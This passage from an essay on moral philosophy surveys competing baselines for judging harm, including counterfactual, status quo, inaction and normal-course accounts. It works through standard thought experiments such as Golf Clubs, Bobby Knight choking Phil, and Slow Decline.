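# Baselines for harm: what would have happened, the status quo, the normal course of events and what was owed

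## How a judgement of harm depends on a comparison

To harm people, on the usual understanding, is to make them worse off. A driver who breaks a pedestrian's leg harms the pedestrian, who fares worse with a broken leg than with a sound one. Many religions teach that one should not cause harm, doctors swear not to in the Hippocratic Oath, and Beckers and colleagues call the idea a critical element of the law. But *What Harm Means* (Zhou, 2026), a survey of the main choices open to a theorist, finds significant disagreement about what counts as harm. The philosopher Ben Bradley, quoted in Johansson and Risberg's *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, thinks the concept is so messy that it should "go the way of phlogiston", the substance that early chemists wrongly believed burning things gave off.

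The phrase "worse off" is incomplete unless it refers to some other situation, real or imagined, in which the person would be better off. That other situation is the baseline against which we judge whether the person suffered harm. In *What is Harming?*, Gardner borrows two terms from the legal philosopher Victor Tadros. The "currency" of harm is whatever a harm reduces, and the "measure" is the relation between the harm and the event that produced it, including any comparison with how the person was, would have been or should have been. Gardner argues that the currency is well-being, meaning how well things go for a person, while the dispute over baselines is about the measure.

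With well-being as the currency, a comparative view of harm fits in one line:

*amount of harm = well-being at the baseline − actual well-being, when that is positive; otherwise zero.*

If the difference is negative, the person has gained relative to that baseline. Only the size of the gap counts, not how high or low the two levels are, and the philosopher Matthew Hanser objected to this. Suppose someone must impose the same fall in well-being either on a person who is thriving or on one whom it will push into misery. Hanser thought the second fall was surely worse. Northcott (2015), in *Harm and Causation*, replies that the example relies on a bad measure, because equal losses of money are unequal losses of well-being and a proper scale would show the poorer person losing more. That reply works for money, but Hanser stipulated equal falls in well-being. A defender of the schema may therefore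 do better to grant that the harms are the same size and add that the worse-off person has the stronger claim to protection.

### One bonus, five baselines

Suppose a worker's well-being is at 100. The employer is wavering between paying a small bonus and closing the branch, and pays the bonus, which raises the worker's well-being to 104. Without the bonus, the branch would have closed and the worker's well-being would have dropped to 90. If the employer had neither paid the bonus nor closed the branch, it would have stayed at 100. The usual bonus in this line of work would have raised it to 110, and the bonus the employer had promised would have raised it to 107. Whether the employer harmed the worker depends on which of these levels we compare with 104.

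| Baseline | Comparison situation | Well-being there | Actual (104) minus baseline | Amount of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo, as it stood just before the act | No bonus yet, branch open | 100 | up 4 | none |
| Counterfactual: what would have happened without the act | Branch closed | 90 | up 14 | none |
| Inaction: the employer does nothing | No bonus, branch open | 100 | up 4 | none |
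| Normal course: what usually happens | Usual bonus | 110 | down 6 | 6 |
| Entitlement: what the employer owed | Promised bonus | 107 | down 3 | 3 |

Two people could agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about whether the employer did any harm. The counterfactual row is the most favourable to the employer, but only because the employer was thinking of closing. If the employer had not been considering closure and would otherwise have paid the usual bonus, the counterfactual baseline would rise from 90 to 110, and the same payment to the same worker would count as a harm of 6.

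*Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (Perry 2003) recounts how the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg ran into the same divergence. Feinberg compared two tests: whether the person is worse off than before, and whether the person is worse off than if the agent had not acted that way. He then described a negligent doctor who improves a patient's condition, but by less than a competent doctor would have. Feinberg wanted to call this harm, although the patient is better off than before. He conceded in a footnote that the verdict follows only if the comparison is with what the doctor *should* have done, which is a third test.

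One response is to accept all the verdicts. Northcott holds that harm is always relative to a contrast, which speakers usually leave unspoken, so the same event can harm a person relative to one contrast but not another. Socrates, for example, seems to have been harmed by sipping hemlock rather than wine, but not by sipping hemlock rather than guzzling it. Northcott adds that once someone has fixed the contrast, the answer is as objective as any claim about what would have happened. Alastair Norcross goes further and gives up plain statements of the form "this act harms that person", keeping only comparisons with particular alternatives. Eggleston defends the plain statements against him in *Some Acts Really Harm*. The relative view describes the bonus case well enough, but it is less help to the employer who has accepted a duty not to harm the staff and wants to know whether paying 104 would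 breach it, because somebody still has to choose the contrast that matters for the duty.

Johansson and Risberg try to avoid choosing a baseline. For them, to harm someone is to adversely affect that person's well-being, and they leave "adversely affect" unanalysed because they think people understand it well enough. People do in many cases, but anyone unsure whether paying less than the promised bonus harms the worker will probably be just as unsure whether it adversely affects the worker.

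### Harming someone and leaving them badly off

The schema defines harm by a difference, so being harmed is not the same as being in a bad state. Northcott takes from Hanser the case of two people with equally dim vision. One lost some of their sight in an accident, and the other was blind until a surgeon gave them partial sight. Most people would say that only the accident victim was harmed. A person can also be harmed without ending up in a bad state, as when an injury reduces a Nobel laureate's mental powers from exceptional to very good.

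Some of the confusion arises because "harm" is both a verb and a noun. In Northcott's usage, to harm someone is to cause a drop in their well-being relative to the contrast, and a harm is the lower state that results, such as blindness rather than the loss of sight. Not everyone agrees that a state must be worse than some alternative to count as a harm. *A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh 2022) distinguishes comparative accounts, on which being worse off constitutes harm, from non-comparative accounts, on which being badly off does.

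Non-comparative accounts of harm look most attractive when the obvious comparisons are unavailable. Gardner discusses a case from Derek Parfit in which a 14-year-old girl conceives a child, Alex, whose life starts badly but is still worth living. Had she waited, she would have had a different child. So Alex has no earlier level of well-being to compare with his bad start, and he would not have led a better life had she not conceived him. Gardner still thinks that the girl harms Alex, and still uses a comparison to explain why. On Gardner's account, the girl causes Alex's bad start, which is a harm because Alex would have more of what is good for him if he existed without it. The baseline is now a world in which Alex exists and gets a better start, rather than a world in which he is not conceived.

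### Harm overall and harm in one respect

A distracted driver is about to hit a pedestrian. A bystander shoves the pedestrian clear, and the pedestrian falls and skins a knee. Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, calls this case Near Accident and concludes that the bystander did no harm, all things considered. Philosophers distinguish this overall harm, which weighs all the good and bad effects together, from harm in one respect, or pro tanto harm, such as the skinned knee. Immerman is concerned with overall harm. Rabenberg, in *Harm*, thinks the everyday word refers to pro tanto harm, or more exactly to events that are harms in themselves and have some harmful feature.

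The effect of the bonus can be divided in the same way. If it came with a move to the night shift, the worker's rise of 4 might consist of a gain of 9 from the money and a loss of 5 from poor sleep. If the baseline is the worker's old position, the employer harmed the worker's sleep but did not harm the worker overall. Subtracting the loss from the gain assumes that money and sleep can be measured on one scale. Feinberg believed that a person's interests add up to a single personal interest, but Perry sees no good reason to think so. If Perry is right, we may only be able to measure harm in particular respects, and a single figure such as 104 is a simplification made for the example.

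The choice of time raises a similar problem. Hanser's example is the hero of the 1970s television series *The Six Million Dollar Man*, who loses the use of his legs in an accident and receives bionic ones that work better. Northcott argues that whether the accident harmed him depends on whether we are asking about his well-being just after the crash or after both the crash and the operation, and that both are fair questions. People who share a baseline can therefore still misunderstand each other about harm if one is considering a particular injury and the other the person's life as a whole.

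### What hangs on the verdict

It matters which row of the table the employer and the worker use, because many people hold that duties not to harm are stricter than duties to help. In Immerman's example, an adult who is supposed to be watching a niece at the beach ignores her and lets her drown. That is extremely bad, but drowning her would have been worse.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* traces the long argument over whether this is right. Philippa Foot based the difference between doing and allowing harm on rights. People have negative rights against interference and positive rights to aid, and it typically takes more to justify interfering with someone than to justify withholding goods or services. Warren Quinn argued that a person's body is their own only if their say over it can override the greater needs of others. If others could injure a person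 whenever they stood to gain more than the person stood to lose, the person's body would in effect belong to the community. Frances Howard-Snyder thought this rationale was no better than one for dividing rights into those over the upper half of the body and those over the lower half, and letting one set win every conflict.

James Rachels denied that the difference between killing and letting die matters in itself. In his example, Smith drowns a young cousin in the bath, while Jones, who has come to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thought Jones was no better than Smith. Quinn replied that the doctrine is about justification. Justifying killing takes much weightier reasons than justifying letting die, but where there are no such reasons the two may be equally bad. This reply seems sound as far as it goes, since neither Smith nor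 Jones has any justification. Jonathan Bennett instead argued that killing seems worse mostly because it is usually easier to avoid.

This debate about doing and allowing harm applies only where there is a harm, and for the worker at 104 that depends on the baseline. If the baseline is what the employer promised, the worker is 3 short and can invoke the stricter duty. The employer has instead made a gift of 4 if the baseline is the worker's earlier position, and the worker can then complain at most of meanness or a broken promise. Someone who sides with Rachels, and extends his doubts to withheld benefits, will think the choice of baseline matters less, because a shortfall of 3 matters equally whether it is called a harm or a withheld benefit.

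The choice of baseline also affects when the state may use coercion. The harm principle, which John Stuart Mill made famous, lets the state interfere with citizens' choices only if those choices harm others or risk harming them (Tahzib, *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle*). Gardner stresses that Mill made harm a necessary condition for interference, not a sufficient one. Even so, the principle could allow interference with the employer who pays less than usual under a normal-course baseline, but not under a counterfactual one, given the threatened closure. The choice also matters in private law because, as Perry notes, courts often award damages to compensate for harm.

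### Why a before-and-after comparison misleads

The most natural baseline is probably the person's condition just before the act. It is often observable and requires no guesswork about what would have happened otherwise, which Immerman considers perhaps its biggest attraction. Immerman's case Slow Decline shows a problem with this baseline. A patient has a disease that makes them feel worse and worse. A doctor's treatment slows the decline without stopping it, so they still end up worse off than before.

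In figures, the patient starts at 60 and ends at 50 with the treatment, but would have ended at 30 without it. Comparing the patient's state before and after treatment would imply that the doctor did a harm of 10. This is plainly wrong, since the disease did the damage and the doctor prevented a further loss of 20. The before-and-after comparison mixes the effects of the disease with those of the treatment. Medical researchers avoid this mistake by comparing patients who received a treatment with patients who did not. Immerman concludes more generally that a good baseline holds external factors constant, meaning factors that the act did not cause and that would have been there anyway. A second illness caused by the treatment would not be external, so it would count against the treatment.

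This problem didn't show up in the bonus example because nothing else was happening to the worker. Suppose a rent rise was about to cost the worker 5 whatever the employer did. The worker would then end at 99 with the bonus, or at 95 if the employer did nothing. The bonus looks like a harm of 1 compared with the worker's starting position of 100, but it is still a gain of 4 compared with the employer doing nothing.

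A defender of the earlier condition as the baseline can try to repair the view by adding a causal requirement. *What it means for an event to harm* (Zhou 2024) defends the view that to harm people is to *cause* them to be worse off than they were before. The treatment in Slow Decline does not cause the decline, so on this view the doctor does no harm. Immerman objects to causal views of this sort with Near Accident, where the shove does cause a carefree pedestrian to end up hurt. But Zhou is defining harm in one respect, and the shove does harm the pedestrian with respect to the knee. The objection works only against an account of overall harm that adopts Zhou's view without counting the collision that the shove prevented.

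A case from Johansson and Risberg, Hampered Recovery, is harder for the view that harm requires a worsening over time. A boy is getting over a long illness and will recover fully if nobody interferes. His mother, who does not want him well, gives him a drug that makes some of his symptoms chronic. She has surely harmed him, yet he is no worse off than he was before. Perry, who also holds that harm requires a worsening over time, considers people who prevent others from recovering. He suggests, very tentatively, that they set back the body's natural potential to heal, but acknowledges that this idea is slippery. It is hard to define that potential without saying how the boy would have fared if his mother had left him alone, which is already a counterfactual baseline.

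## What would have happened otherwise

Many philosophers think that harm always consists in a gap like the one in Hampered Recovery, between how the boy fares and how he would have fared without the drug. Their view is the counterfactual comparative account, which Carlson (2018), in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, calls probably the most widely held account of harm, before going on to attack it. In its standard form:

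*An event harms a person overall if and only if the person would have been better off, on balance, had the event not occurred.*

With "worse" in place of "better", the formula defines benefit. Acts are one kind of event, so the formula covers both a punch and a falling branch.

Philosophers usually describe what would have happened in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. Hanna (2015), in *Harm: Omission, Preemption, Freedom*, compares the person's actual well-being with their well-being in the closest possible world where the event does not occur. To find that world, one removes the event, changes as little else as possible, and sees how the person's life goes from there. In Slow Decline, the closest world without the treatment still contains the disease, so the doctor is credited with slowing it. If the agent would have done something else instead, the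 baseline includes that other act, which causes most of the problems described below.

The rule needs some care when the event is only possible. Carlson's example is an escape from a North Korean labour camp. Whether escaping would benefit you depends on how it compares with staying in the camp, not with your actual life, in which you were presumably never in a camp.

Part of the account's appeal is that it explains how death can harm people, even though they feel no pain once dead and it is hard to say that death puts them in a bad state. On the counterfactual account, death harms people by depriving them of the good life they would otherwise have had, and it does not harm them overall if the rest of their life would have been miserable. Klocksiem (2012), in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, lists five serious objections, including Parfit's cases like that of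 Alex and the complaint that the account counts many harms where there is only one. Most later debate has been about two others. The omission problem is that the account counts mere failures to benefit as harms, and the preemption problem is that it fails to count harms that prevented something at least as bad.

### The omission problem

Ben Bradley's case Golf Clubs is the standard example. Batman buys some golf clubs to give to Robin, who would have been happy to have them. The Joker talks Batman into keeping them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had not changed his mind, so the account implies that the change of mind harmed Robin. Bradley finds this implausible, because "merely failing to benefit someone does not constitute harming that person".

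Defenders of the account point out that it does not count every missed benefit as a harm, though it would be hopeless if it did. It applies to events, and often there is no event whose absence would have brought about the benefit. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it. Hanna argues that, without that decision, Batman might well have dithered or forgotten the idea, and Robin would still have had no Batmobile. Golf Clubs is different because Batman already meant to hand the clubs over.

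This defence depends on a claim about which events exist. In *Doing Harm*, Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023) consider Jimmy, whose friend decides not to give him a $50 bill. If Jimmy's *not receiving* the bill is an event, then it harmed him, because without it he would have been $50 richer. Even if he had received the $50, his not receiving a $1,000 bill would have harmed him. A defender of the account therefore has to deny that such "negative" events exist. Denying this seems reasonable, though it is odd for a theory of harm to depend on it.

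Feit (2017), in *Harming by Failing to Benefit*, accepts the verdict on Golf Clubs and argues that such cases are harms of a preventive kind. Hanna agrees, and argues from a case in which the Joker prevents Robin from getting the clubs, but only by changing Batman's mind. Preventing a benefit can harm someone, as when a thief steals a medicine on its way to a dying patient. The Joker likewise harms Robin, though only slightly. But Batman's change of mind has the same effect on Robin, so if the effect is what makes the Joker's act harmful, the change of mind is harmful too. Hanna suspects that people resist this conclusion because they tend to moralise harm, and the Joker is meddling while Batman is merely keeping his own property.

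The argument does show that it is hard to condemn the Joker and acquit Batman on the basis of the effect alone. Hanna offers a way to acquit them both, by setting a minimum size below which a loss does not count as harm. That only helps with small presents. If Batman had been about to give Robin a fortune, his change of mind would be a large harm. Hanna replies that a large harm need not carry much moral weight. This is consistent, but if Batman can inflict a large harm for almost any reason, the special strictness of duties not to harm must come from something other than harm as the account defines it. Feit, too, defends his account by giving harm a smaller role in moral theory than philosophers usually do. *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) argues that this defence is unsuccessful.

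Klocksiem has tried twice to avoid the verdict. His 2012 defence uses a simpler case, in which Archie buys a hat for Jughead and then decides to keep it. Klocksiem thinks the change of mind shows that Archie's intention was shaky, so Archie would probably have kept the hat even without that decision. Hanna points out that this depends on why Archie changed his mind. If a pretentious fashion critic mocked the hat and Archie began to worry that Jughead would dislike it, he might well have ignored the critic and given Jughead the hat if he hadn't decided to keep it.

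The second attempt, in Klocksiem (2022), *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account*, separates whether a harm occurred from who did it. On this view, Robin suffers a harm, but Batman does not *do* harm unless he is responsible for it, either by making a significant causal contribution or by breaching an obligation. Batman was passive and had no obligation to give Robin anything, so he does no harm. Carlson and colleagues object that anyone who does something that is a harm to Robin thereby harms Robin, just as anyone who performs a kick thereby kicks.

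They also have a more damaging case, More Golf. Batman now has two new sets of clubs, one superb and one very good. He gives Robin the very good set, which makes Robin much happier, but if he hadn't, he would have given him the superb one. Because Batman is active, Klocksiem's view implies that he harms Robin, although he would have done no harm by keeping both sets. A view that lets people avoid doing harm by being less generous is surely mistaken.

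Johansson and Risberg originally devised the same case as an objection to Duncan Purves's proposal. Purves keeps the counterfactual comparison but adds that an event harms people only if it makes them end up at their level of well-being, rather than allowing them to. When Batman keeps the clubs, he merely allows Robin to carry on as before, so Purves gets Golf Clubs right. But when Batman hands over the very good set, he makes Robin end up at his level of well-being, and Robin would have been happier with the superb set, so the proposal still counts the gift as a harm.

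More Golf suggests that the problem arises whenever the agent would otherwise have done something unusually good for the person, even when the agent's behavior isn't an omission. The case of the employer who pays a small bonus but would otherwise have paid the usual one has the same structure.

### The preemption problem

The opposite problem arises when the agent would otherwise have done something unusually bad. Alastair Norcross imagines the basketball coach Bobby Knight, famous for his temper, taking offence at something said by a philosopher, whom later writers call Phil. Knight chokes Phil, partially crushing his windpipe and permanently damaging his voice box. If Knight had not used what he learned in anger-management classes, he would have torn Phil's arms off instead. Phil is better off choked than dismembered, so the counterfactual account implies that Knight did not harm Phil and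 even benefited him.

Bradley gives a version in which nobody acts. Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and an instant later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him had he still been alive. He would have died anyway, so the heart attack did not leave him worse off, and the account implies that it did not harm him.

The verdict about the heart attack is easier to accept. Klocksiem and Hanna both hold that the heart attack harmed Batman in one respect but not overall. Bradley himself grants that this is somewhat plausible, since if Batman knew he was about to die either way, he would have little reason to care whether the heart attack or the cannonball killed him, unless one was more painful. But it is unclear in what respect, apart from the pain, the heart attack harmed him. It did not deprive him of any future life, because the cannonball would have killed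 him anyway.

Hanna's answer uses Feit's idea of plural harm, on which several events can harm a person together even if none does so alone. Batman would have lived if neither the heart attack nor the cannonball strike had occurred, so together they deprived him of his future. The heart attack is harmful in one respect because it belongs to that pair. The same idea applies to two simultaneous bullets that would each have been fatal alone. The answer is good as long as there is a second event.

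In the choking case, the dismemberment never happened, so it cannot be added to the choking. Hanna notes that Feit's account still implies that the choking benefited Phil. That might be right if Knight had no control over himself. Hanna compares someone who is turning into the Hulk and roughly bundles a bystander into a basement because that is the only way to avoid smashing them. The rough treatment is plausibly for the bystander's benefit. The choking is a problem for Feit's account because Knight could have walked away.

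Hanna therefore proposes a separate rule for free acts. Such an act harms someone overall if the person would have been better off in the closest world where the agent does not freely perform an act *of that type*. The agent's fundamental intention determines the type. This is roughly the intention needed to explain both what the agent did and what they would otherwise have done. Knight's fundamental intention was to hurt Phil. If Knight had not performed any act of that type, Phil would not have been hurt, so the choking harmed him.

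Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, replies with a different Knight, who has the delusion that hitting people with a baseball bat makes them better people. If this Knight had not set out to hurt Phil, he would have set out to help him with the bat, which would have been even worse than the choking. Hanna's rule then implies that the choking did no harm. Hanna answers a similar case, in which Knight kicks Phil to stop himself from stealing Phil's life savings. If Knight really lacks control over what he will do later, the kick is a benefit. If he does have control, his fundamental intention was to steal from Phil *or* kick him. It is hard to see any reason to say that the deluded Knight likewise intended to choke Phil or hit him with a bat, except to get the right verdict about harm.

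Aaron Thieme locates the mistake elsewhere. In Thieme's *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, Jill punches Jack, a rising film star, and disfigures him so badly that he only gets parts as a villain in bad films. She could easily have left him alone, but she would in fact have shot him dead. *Punching* Jack left him better off than not punching him would have. *Attacking* Jack left him worse off than not attacking him would have. Thieme thinks the counterfactual account goes wrong by treating both comparisons as equally relevant, and gives a rule for choosing between them:

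1. Take all the outcomes that the agent's available acts could lead to.
2. Divide them into those that are close enough to the best to be worth wanting for the person and those that are not. An outcome belongs in the good group if, from the person's point of view, it resembles the best outcome more than the worst.
3. Compare the two broad acts that correspond to the groups, such as leaving Jack alone and attacking him. A particular act harms the person if it is a way of performing the broad act that leaves them worse off.

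Jack's ruined career belongs with his death in the bad group, so the punch harms him. But the rule seems to give this result only because the punch is severe. If Jack's well-being is 100 when Jill leaves him alone and 0 when she shoots him, a punch that leaves him at 30 is closer to the worst outcome, but a light punch that leaves him at 90 is much closer to the best. If total well-being were the only measure of resemblance, the rule would count the light punch as a benefit. Thieme lets other things count towards resemblance, such as a particular episode of pain, and admits that the dividing line is vague. Still, it would be surprising if the pain of a light punch were enough to group a life at 90 with being shot.

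The question underlying these proposals is whether to hold fixed what the agent would otherwise have freely chosen. Thieme (2025), in *Actualism and Joint Harm*, argues that the leading accounts of harm get into trouble because they hold it fixed. A very simple alternative is what Carlson calls the Maximizing Account, on which an act harms someone if at least one act open to the agent would have left that person better off. Knight could have left Phil alone, so the choking is a harm. But this account faces the omission problem in its worst form, because it implies that if you could have given your savings to a stranger this morning and did anything else, you harmed the stranger.

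Carlson's own case against the counterfactual account, Darts, brings out what is odd about its baseline. You have one dart and two boards.

| Where the dart lands | Prize |
|---|---|
| Board 1 | $1,000 |
| The thin ring around board 1, too narrow to hit on purpose | $1,200 |
| Board 2 | $100 |
| Anywhere else | nothing |

Suppose that if you hit board 1, you would otherwise have just caught the ring and won $1,200. If you hit board 2, you would otherwise have missed everything and won nothing. Then winning $1,000 on board 1 harms you, and winning $100 on board 2 benefits you. Yet nobody has any reason to aim at board 2. The verdicts conflict with good sense because each throw has its own baseline. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg defend the more general principle that a harmful act cannot leave a person much better off than a beneficial alternative would. Feit objects that their argument relies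 on questionable counterfactuals, in which a different present requires a different past. That objection has little force against Darts, where the difference between a hit and a near miss is a slight change in the throw.

### Letting the conversation choose

Norcross uses cases like the choking to reach a more radical conclusion, that no single baseline is correct. He thinks an act harms people if it leaves them worse off than the *appropriate alternative* would have, and that which alternative is appropriate depends on the conversation, mostly on what the speakers have in mind. He imagines that his father writes a will leaving him half the estate. Without a will he would have inherited everything, but he has been a bad son and deserves nothing. It may be true to say that the will harmed him when people are discussing his plans to invest the whole estate, and equally true to say that it benefited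 him when they are discussing how he treated his father.

Norcross reaches this view by rejecting three readings of "if the act had not been performed". The first is the closest world without the act, and the choking case counts against it. The other two are that the agent stays still and that the agent is absent. Against these, Norcross describes a scientist who is about to put a victim through excruciating pain but lets a visitor take over the controls. There are a hundred buttons. Button 99 makes the pain slightly less than it would be if the visitor pressed nothing, button 98 makes it slightly less again, and so on down to button 0, which prevents it altogether. The visitor presses 99. On both readings, the visitor has benefited the victim. Norcross thinks this is clearly wrong, since the visitor could have pressed 0.

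Eggleston gives up the closest-world reading because of the choking case, but defends the other two by reversing Norcross's button case. Vincent is about to enjoy extreme pleasure. Angela can press 99 to reduce it slightly, or any lower button to reduce it further, down to 0, which leaves him with none. She presses 99. Although she could have left him with no pleasure, she seems to have harmed him slightly, because she took some of it away. By the same reasoning, the visitor who presses 99 in Norcross's case does the victim some good, and deserves contempt for doing so little. This seems right. The visitor's conduct is appalling because the visitor withheld help.

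Eggleston also objects to the idea that the meaning of "harm" shifts with the conversation. If it did, someone could correctly say, "Yesterday I called that act a harm, and what I said was true, but the act was not a harm." English speakers know that what "I" and "here" refer to depends on who is speaking and where, but hardly any of them suspect this of "harm". Immerman adds that letting the context decide does not even help with the choking case. People who have just heard the story have the dismemberment in mind as the alternative, and they still think that Knight harmed Phil. Norcross could reply that dismemberment is not the *appropriate* alternative, but he would have to explain why not. The obvious explanation is that Knight could have left Phil alone, which is true whatever the conversation is about.

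### Doing nothing as the baseline

Immerman builds the "worse than nothing" account on that explanation. On this account, you harm people if and only if you leave them worse off than if you had done nothing to them. This inaction baseline is close to the staying-still reading that Eggleston defends, except that the comparison is with doing nothing *to that person*.

Immerman supports it with some general lessons about baselines. One, from Slow Decline, is that a good baseline holds outside factors constant. A second, from the choking, is that it replaces the act with something neutral. Dismemberment isn't neutral, because an act can be far better than dismemberment and still be terrible. An unusually kind alternative isn't neutral either. In Immerman's case Kind Words, someone cheers up a sad friend with a few kind words, but would otherwise have taken her out for a meal. The meal would have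 cheered her up more, so the counterfactual baseline makes the kind words a harm.

Immerman suggests that a neutral act must at least neither help nor harm. That would be circular as part of a definition of harm, but Immerman uses it only to test candidate baselines, and thinks doing nothing to someone passes the test. Immerman rejects another candidate, doing one's duty and no more, on the ground that harm and obligation are independent.

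With some figures made up for illustration, the two baselines compare as follows.

| Case | Actual well-being | Had the act not occurred | Had the agent done nothing to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golf Clubs: Batman keeps the clubs | 100 | 105, so a harm of 5 | 100, so no harm |
| More Golf: Batman gives the very good set | 108 | 110, so a harm of 2 | 100, so no harm |
| Knight chokes Phil | 60 | 10, so no harm | 100, so a harm of 40 |

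The inaction baseline gives the verdict most people want in every row, but it does less well when somebody else is waiting to act. In Immerman's case Rival Gangs, two gangsters from rival gangs both have orders to kill a politician. One kills him, knowing that the other would otherwise have done so. The politician would still be dead if the killer had done nothing, so the killer did him no harm on the worse-than-nothing account. Immerman points out that the counterfactual account has the same result. He compares the case to one in which a rescuer pushes a pedestrian out of the way of one car and into the path of another. The pedestrian would have died anyway, and Immerman thinks the rescuer neither harmed nor benefited her.

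Many people will find the gangster harder to acquit than the rescuer. Plural harm does not help, because the rival never fires a shot, just as Knight never tears off Phil's arms. So the inaction baseline excludes the worse things that *the agent* would have done but still includes those that others would have done. This is why it gives the right answer in Near Accident, where the bystander's shove should get credit for averting the danger from the oncoming car.

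### What counts as doing nothing to someone

Immerman acknowledges forerunners, including Alan Donagan's *The Theory of Morality* (1977) and Jonathan Bennett's *The Act Itself* (1995). Both books are mainly about the difference between doing and allowing, but they show that inaction is harder to define than it looks. Donagan contrasted an agent's interventions with the course nature would have taken if the agent had lost all power to act. Bennett considered the ways the agent could have moved. Roughly, on his view, an agent makes something happen if most of the other ways the agent could have moved would have prevented it, and allows it if most would not have.

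Donagan's and Bennett's tests give different results in one of Bennett's cases. A man is in a room full of floating metallic dust, and if he stays perfectly still, the dust will settle and complete an electric circuit. If he does so, he does not intervene in the course of nature by Donagan's test, but he brings about whatever the circuit sets off by Bennett's, because almost any movement would have stirred up the dust. If the circuit gives someone a shock, a baseline of bodily stillness implies that the man did no harm, even if he stayed still on purpose.

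"Doing nothing *to someone*" cannot mean having no effect on them at all, either. Immerman notes that breathing in a shared room uses up a little of the other person's oxygen. One suggestion is to read "nothing" as "virtually nothing". Another is to read it as "nothing that harms or benefits", but then the definition of harm becomes circular. Immerman does not choose between them.

Timing is also a problem, because Immerman compares the act with the agent's doing nothing during the same period. Suppose Knight chokes Phil for ten seconds. If he had done nothing to Phil for those ten seconds, he might still have been furious afterward and torn Phil's arms off. The choking would once again leave Phil better off than the baseline. To avoid this, the period of inaction must last at least until Knight's temper has cooled, but the phrase "doing nothing" doesn't specify how long that period is.

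The length of the period also matters when Batman gives Robin the clubs and then takes them back. Immerman says that Batman's conduct as a whole leaves Robin no worse off than if Batman had done nothing, but that taking the clubs back, considered alone, does harm Robin. That describes the puzzle fairly, but it means that two people can both use an inaction baseline and disagree because they divide up the agent's conduct differently.

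The words "to someone" matter most when the agent affects a person through somebody else. Immerman considers a version of Golf Clubs in which Batman gives the clubs to the Joker. Batman acts, but in Immerman's view he does not harm Robin, because he leaves Robin no worse off than if he had done nothing to him. Hanna's thief steals medicine on its way to a dying patient, without ever touching the patient. If interfering with the delivery counts as doing something to the patient, it is not obvious why giving the clubs to the Joker doesn't count as doing something to Robin. If interfering with the delivery doesn't count, the thief did not harm the patient, which is hard to believe. The natural way to distinguish the cases is that Batman was entitled to give the clubs away and the thief was not entitled to take the medicine. But the inaction baseline was appealing because it could do without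 facts about entitlement.

Carers are the hardest case for the account. Immerman describes a man, Bob, who adopts a dog and then neglects it. The baseline is Bob doing nothing to the dog, which is what he does, so he does not leave it worse off. Immerman accepts that the neglect is a failure to benefit rather than a harm, but insists that it can still be very wrong. Someone who walks past a drowning child out of indifference behaves far worse than someone who accidentally steps on a stranger's foot, although only the second person does any harm. This shows that calling neglect a failure to benefit does not excuse it, but not that the description is correct, and many people would readily say that Bob harmed his dog. The counterfactual baseline is no more reliable here, because it counts the neglect as a benefit if Bob would otherwise have beaten the dog.

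A defender of the inaction baseline could start the comparison earlier and treat the adoption and the neglect as one course of conduct. If Bob had never adopted the dog, the shelter staff would have fed it, so on this reading he did harm it. The same goes for a nurse who accepts a night shift and then ignores the patients, if another nurse would have taken the shift instead. But this only works when somebody else would have stepped in. Suppose Bob found the dog starving on a mountain where nobody else would have come, looked after it at home for a month, and then stopped feeding it. The dog lived a month longer than it would have if he had done nothing from the start. We can say that he harmed it by stopping only if we compare its hunger with the meals that a dog in someone's care usually gets, or with those that Bob by then owed it.

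## The normal course of events

We use a normal-course baseline when we compare Bob's dog with other dogs in someone's care. We ask how owners usually treat their dogs, rather than what Bob would otherwise have done, and count any shortfall as harm. This baseline gets several of the hard cases right. Bob harms his dog, because owners normally feed their dogs. Knight harms Phil even though he would otherwise have torn Phil's arms off, because coaches normally leave philosophers alone. But "normal" has more than one meaning, and the verdict can depend on which one we use.

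### Four senses of "normal"

"Normal" can mean frequent, as when we call it normal to own a phone. It can also mean usual for one person or relationship, so that six hours' sleep is abnormal for someone who always gets four. Doctors use it for a body that works as it should. And it can mean that people are following a norm, such as a law, a promise or a moral rule.

What is normal in one of these senses is often not normal in another. McGrath points out in *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory* (2002) that it is normal for tadpoles to grow into frogs, even though predators usually eat them first. All four senses differ in the following example. Suppose Rosa lives in a town where most dogs have worms and most owners do nothing about it. The town requires one treatment a year. Rosa has always given her dog a monthly tablet, which keeps it nearly free of worms. This year she gives it none,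 and its well-being drops to 70, the same as that of most dogs in the town.

| Sense of "normal" | Comparison situation | Well-being there | Amount of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | No treatment, like most dogs in the town | 70 | none |
| Required by a norm | One treatment a year | 75 | 5 |
| Usual for this owner and dog | A tablet every month | 85 | 15 |
| Proper biological functioning | No worms at all | 90 | 20 |

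People easily shift from one sense of "normal" to another. In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) think that people often substitute one kind of norm for another because it is easier to think about how people ought to behave than to gather statistics on how they do. As an example of this going badly, they mention that less than a hundred years ago, schools often forced left-handed children to write with their right hands, as if what most people do were what everyone should do.

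### Causes as departures from the normal

The most detailed work on the normal course of events is about causes rather than harms. It bears on harm because picking out a cause means comparing what happened with some other way things could have gone, and that alternative might also serve as a baseline for harm. In *Causation in the Law*, the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré asked why people name only one or two causes when every event depends on a great many conditions. For example, a house fire needs oxygen as much as it needs a spark, but people don't say that oxygen caused it.

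*Commonsense Causation in the Law* (Summers, 2018) quotes Hart and Honoré's view that a cause is essentially something that "interferes with or intervenes in the course of events" that would normally take place. Oxygen is always there, so it is a mere condition of a fire, while the short circuit that makes the difference is the cause. In a laboratory where the staff take special precautions to keep oxygen out, the oxygen could well be the cause. Hart and Honoré added that what is normal very often depends on habit, custom or convention. They also gave a special place to free and deliberate acts, which can count as causes even when they are quite predictable.

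On this account, failing to do something can also be a cause. People say someone caught a cold because they didn't wrap up, since wrapping up is the normal precaution.

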